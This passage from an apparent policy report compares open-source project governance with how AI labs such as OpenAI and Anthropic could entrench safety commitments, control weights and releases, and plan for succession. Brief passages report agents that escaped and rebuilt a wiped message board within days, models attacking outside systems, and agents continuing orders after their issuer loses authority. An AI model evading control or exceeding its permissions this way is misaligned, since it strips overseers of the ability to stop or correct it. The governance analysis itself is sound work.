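Python's core developers knew the candidates for their council and had to live with its decisions, which seldom made any of them much richer or poorer. A limit on how many council members could work for the same employer addressed the main financial conflict of interest that remained.

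The obvious voters at a lab are the staff, who understand the models better than customers or shareholders do, but many of them own shares. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that competition for talent pushed some researchers' pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher who owned $20 million of shares would lose $1 million if the staff voted for a safety delay that cut the share price by 5 percent.

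She may vote for it anyway, because she can afford the loss and may have joined the lab to make AI safer, but most of her colleagues might not. A limit per employer wouldn't help, since all the voters work for the same company. Barring employees with large shareholdings from voting would exclude many senior researchers, who know the most. A lab could let staff elect a minority of a safety committee and give the other seats to outsiders without shares. The committee would then hear from people who know the models without depending on their votes.

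Anthropic's Class E shares give employees a narrower role. According to Popular AI, the shares carry votes on specified protections, so staff cannot use them to run the company. These votes are more like Debian members' votes on the project's founding promises than Python's council elections.

### An entrenched commitment

Debian's three-to-one rule protects a short public text, and members can usually tell whether a proposal contradicts it. A lab can put a similar promise in its charter. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment fund Variant, explains that a Delaware company cannot remove the rights of a class of shares unless that class agrees. A guardian with its own class of shares can therefore protect its powers, if the charter provides no other way to bypass them.

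Few companies protect their purpose this carefully. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all 19 PBCs then trading on American markets. Only four required a supermajority to weaken the mission, though 13 of the other 15 required one to change other parts of the charter. Gaps in the wording can also weaken a supermajority rule. The Trade Desk, an advertising company, had a two-thirds rule, but a Delaware court let it move its legal home to Nevada on a simple majority because the rule did not explicitly cover such a move.

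Labs keep most of their safety commitments in policies that they can revise themselves. Variant suggests putting a promise in the charter that a court could check, such as releasing frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. But a named evaluation may be useless within a year, and a lab could then keep its promise by passing an obsolete test. A better charter would entrench the procedure, so that a body outside management chooses the evaluation and must consent before release. It would also have to rule out exemptions by simple majority, which Debian's members used to release software that did not meet their promise.

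### A separate owner of key assets

The WordPress Foundation could not restrain Matt Mullenweg because he owned WordPress.org. At a lab, the equivalent assets are the model weights and the computers. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust have special voting rights, but the companies hold the weights, and suppliers own many of the computers.

A lab could also give its guardian some operating control. It could encrypt a new model and split the key, so that engineers needed a code from the trust to move the model onto the servers customers use. Engineers would still have to run the model for testing, and someone with that access might copy it, so the split key would stop a hurried release more reliably than a determined one. A lab could also sign a contract barring its cloud supplier from serving a new model without the trust's written consent. The risk of a lawsuit would give the supplier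 a reason to refuse, even though it would lose revenue by doing so.

### Can anyone fork a lab?

OpenAI's founders once promised something close to a right to fork. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) describes the lab's 2015 commitment to develop its technology as open source. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages in 2019, then offered GPT-3 only as a paid service and kept the model's inner workings secret.

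People who leave a lab now can take their knowledge but not the model's weights. They would have to train a new model on computers that their old employer may already have reserved. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

That sum exaggerates the cost of starting a rival, because it covers many years of training models and serving customers. Anthropic began when a group left OpenAI without OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand. Reaching the frontier had therefore used only about $10 billion of that money, though customers' payments also covered a large part of Anthropic's costs. Well-known researchers could perhaps raise that much. But Anthropic needed years to become a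 serious competitor, whereas the developers who forked Redis published a test release within four weeks. A threat to leave is much weaker if the people in charge have years to prepare.

Staff can leave a lab faster if a rich company hires them, as Microsoft offered to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023. They would then work under that company's promises instead of the lab's.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets other people copy and adapt the models. Those people often lack the data and code needed to retrain a model from scratch, and they have to pay to run it. Character.AI's computing costs still exceeded its revenue after it turned to published models.

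Forking also protects a licence better than it protects safety. Every copy of the old Redis code helped keep free software available. If a lab published its model's weights, users could keep a safe version after a new leader weakened the safeguards, but other people could take the same weights and remove the safeguards. If the model could help someone design a pathogen, a lab that kept the weights private could refuse such requests and ban users who persisted. After publication, safety would depend on the least careful person with a copy, and nobody could recall every copy.

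Publishing weights makes more sense for weaker models, where it limits a company's power over its users and lets outsiders study the system. A lab that promised to prevent large-scale harm cannot enforce that promise by letting others copy its most dangerous models.

### A written continuity procedure

The Linux succession plan assigns a known group to meet after an emergency, and several developers can already publish changes. A lab could easily do the same because it has a board, knows who its staff are and can pay for backup administrators. A plan costs little and need not slow research.

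A lab's plan would have to work faster than the Linux one, which allows up to two weeks to announce the next steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that AI agents may keep following an order after the person who issued it is no longer in charge. The plan should specify who can stop training runs and agents from the first hour, and who decides on releases until a new chief executive starts. OpenAI's chief executive can already designate an alternate for release decisions. That would be enough if the chief executive fell ill, but it may not help if both people are involved in the same dispute.

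Rosenbacke and colleagues would put little trust in a power to stop that nobody has used or tested. A lab could rehearse by announcing that its chief executive was unreachable and timing how long the deputy took to pause a training run. A similar rehearsal would have shown Ruth's council that it couldn't log in. The sunset on the Anthropic founders' Class F share determines who votes after they leave, but not who can operate the systems.

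### Staged vetting of successors

Linux developers can judge a likely successor from years of working with them. A lab can also check a candidate's identity and employment history, which would make a false identity like Jia Tan's harder to maintain, though a genuine employee could still take a bribe.

It is harder to find out whether a candidate would keep an expensive promise. Good research doesn't reveal this, just as good patches didn't reveal Jia Tan's intentions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs record each important decision before acting on it, including the evidence, any objections, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. The records are meant for accountability, but a board choosing a chief executive could also use them to see which candidate had delayed a launch after a warning and which had overruled a warning without giving a reason. Ambitious managers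 would soon learn to write flattering records, so the board should also talk to the people who objected.

A lab could hand over authority for releases in stages, starting with less risky ones. It should require a second person to approve every release throughout the handover, to avoid the weakness at XZ Utils, where either maintainer could publish alone.

### Who can enforce a purpose

Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets narrow limits on enforcing this duty:

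- The stated purpose does not create a duty to outsiders. Someone harmed by a model would need another legal ground to sue.
- Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2 percent.
- Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning stock does not by itself make a director conflicted.

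OpenAI's shares are not listed, so shareholders would need a 2 percent stake to sue its directors for neglecting the mission. That stake would be worth $28 billion at the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Few holders besides the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft have that much. Anthropic is listed, so a group of former employees with $2 million of stock between them could bring such a suit. An outside investor who wanted to enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's trust would need 10 percent of the relevant votes, which would cost far more.

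Winning would be much harder than getting into court. Suppose the safety team asks for three more months of testing. The directors read its report, discuss it and release the model anyway, because they fear a less careful competitor will take the lead. They have weighed the interests, so a judge would very probably leave the decision alone. If they had refused to read the report, stockholders could argue that the decision was uninformed. Variant says that no court has yet held a company to its public-benefit purpose, and that a successful claimant could get an order to change course but no money. PBCs must report on their purpose to stockholders at least every two years, but the law does not require them to make those reports public.

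State attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf, which gave them influence over OpenAI's restructuring. Murray and Andhov take Musk's defeat as a sign that it is hard to rely on private individuals for this enforcement. Delaware's PBC law gives the attorney general no similar role, so officials have less power to enforce Anthropic's purpose than the OpenAI Foundation's.

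An attorney general can also restrain a guardian. The Hershey Trust owns about 8 percent of the chocolate company's stock but has about 81 percent of the votes. When the trust moved to sell the company in 2002, the other shareholders could not outvote it, so Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale.

A purpose trust exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people. The clothing company Patagonia gave one all of its voting stock and 2 percent of its equity, and gave the rest to a non-profit that funds climate work. The people who control the company therefore gain nothing by selling it. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk has about 77 percent of the votes and 28 percent of the equity, and its charter forbids it to sell its controlling shares. Research cited by Variant found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as comparable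 firms, take less risk and survive longer. But their founders may have chosen this form because the businesses were already stable, so the form may explain only part of these results.

Variant warns that such control makes it harder to raise money. But the investors in Anthropic's record share sale cannot outvote its founders, so a lab that is promising enough can evidently insist on such control.

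The guardian's seats need as much protection as its powers. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as a new company, Magnum, which decided that the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them.

### Anchors outside the founders' control

Some safeguards could outlast any founder because outsiders or ordinary staff operate them. Most of the new ones are voluntary.

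| Safeguard | Voluntary? | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | None for the outside auditors |
| Evaluators working inside the labs | Yes | They can warn |
| Early government access to models | Yes | None |
| California's law on safety frameworks | No | The state can fine a lab that breaks its published framework |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | OpenAI agreed to it as a condition of its restructuring | A committee can halt a release |
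| Staff pressure | Informal | Staff can persuade, refuse to work or resign |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the one-page accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

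The auditors have no deadline. A lab that hires its own auditor can presumably replace one it finds too strict, and a new chief executive could abandon the arrangement without breaking a law. The accord does mention possible future laws, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

In September, Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Mowshowitz understands from the prospectus that Anthropic will do this even if the rest of the industry does not. Evaluators could tell directors things that managers leave out, which OpenAI's board badly needed in 2023. How useful their warnings are depends on who receives them. At OpenAI, evaluators could go to a committee that can halt a release. Anthropic's trust could do less with a warning, since its main power is to replace directors.

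The federal government has also avoided giving itself a veto. A June order offers national security agencies early access to models with strong cyberattack skills, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that they cannot block a launch. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) ranks the labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest of the AI governance designs it compares, because no institution can use them to make a lab change, delay or withdraw a model.

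Staff have more influence than their formal powers suggest. International Business Times, summarising an October Axios report, describes elite researchers who publicly criticise their employers and push executives towards stronger safety measures and government oversight. Executives have good reason to listen because these researchers' skills are scarce. But their influence has limits. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems.

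Staff pressure can also favour a founder over the people overseeing the company, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. Such pressure may weaken if Anthropic succeeds in using AI to do much of its AI research, because the company would then depend less on any group of researchers and have less to lose if they resigned.

### When founder control helps

Spreading power widely doesn't always protect a mission. Public shareholders may have little in common except an interest in the share price, and a hostile buyer can purchase their votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports Anthropic's argument that its safety mission requires the founders and the trust to keep control, no matter who buys the most stock. Founders chose the mission, and their reputations suffer if they abandon it. Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its own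 share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he also expects public investors to make those decisions harder.

Running an ordinary company may not give founders enough power to protect its mission. Variant describes how the founders of the classified-ads website Craigslist tried to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from making the site more commercial. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down their defence because directors of an ordinary company could not protect its "culture" at shareholders' expense. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives directors more freedom to put a mission ahead of profit, and supervoting shares let founders keep directors who use that freedom.

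The same shares protect a founder who has no such mission, or who changes his mind. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and has a majority of the votes. In 2024 most outside shareholders voted to give the lead independent director more power over the board's agenda, and Zuckerberg's votes alone defeated the proposal. Founder control is therefore most useful for a promise the founder still believes in, and it needs an independent check in case the founder stops. Anthropic's trust is meant to be such a check, but the founders can overrule it if the employees agree.

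### How far the comparison goes

Someone could reasonably object that open-source projects are too different from AI labs to teach them much. Debian's members can read the code they vote on, whereas Ellen Aprill, the non-profit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish very much. Volunteers can keep Debian going on modest donations, but a lab without investors may be unable to pay for its next model. A Debian vote takes about a month, but when OpenAI wiped the message board its escaped agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. A project can usually reverse a bad decision, while a lab cannot take back a dangerous model once others have copied it.

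Because of these differences, a fork would not work as a safety measure at an AI lab, and several of the other mechanisms would be weaker. An elected council depends on voters who can see what they are deciding, and a long public debate is possible only when there is time for it. The success of these two mechanisms in open source is therefore poor evidence that either would work at a lab.

The objection is less persuasive about why such arrangements fail. The WordPress Foundation and OpenAI's 2023 board both had formal powers that they could not use without people or equipment someone else controlled. WordPress's free licence did not prevent this dependence. OpenAI's wealth probably made it worse, because the company relied on one supplier for its computers and on staff whom a rival was eager to hire.

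Rosenbacke and colleagues, without relying on open source, make a similar distinction between the technical ability to stop an AI system and whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use it. They also examined 50 older safeguards, including the missile-site inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other in 1987. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The list can't show how often such a start succeeds, because failed safeguards are easier to forget, but it suggests that a lab need not wait for its competitors before making its own controls work.

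A lab's directors could start by asking whose login, signature or machine they would need in order to stop a model immediately, and whether that person would cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough for outsiders to answer these questions.
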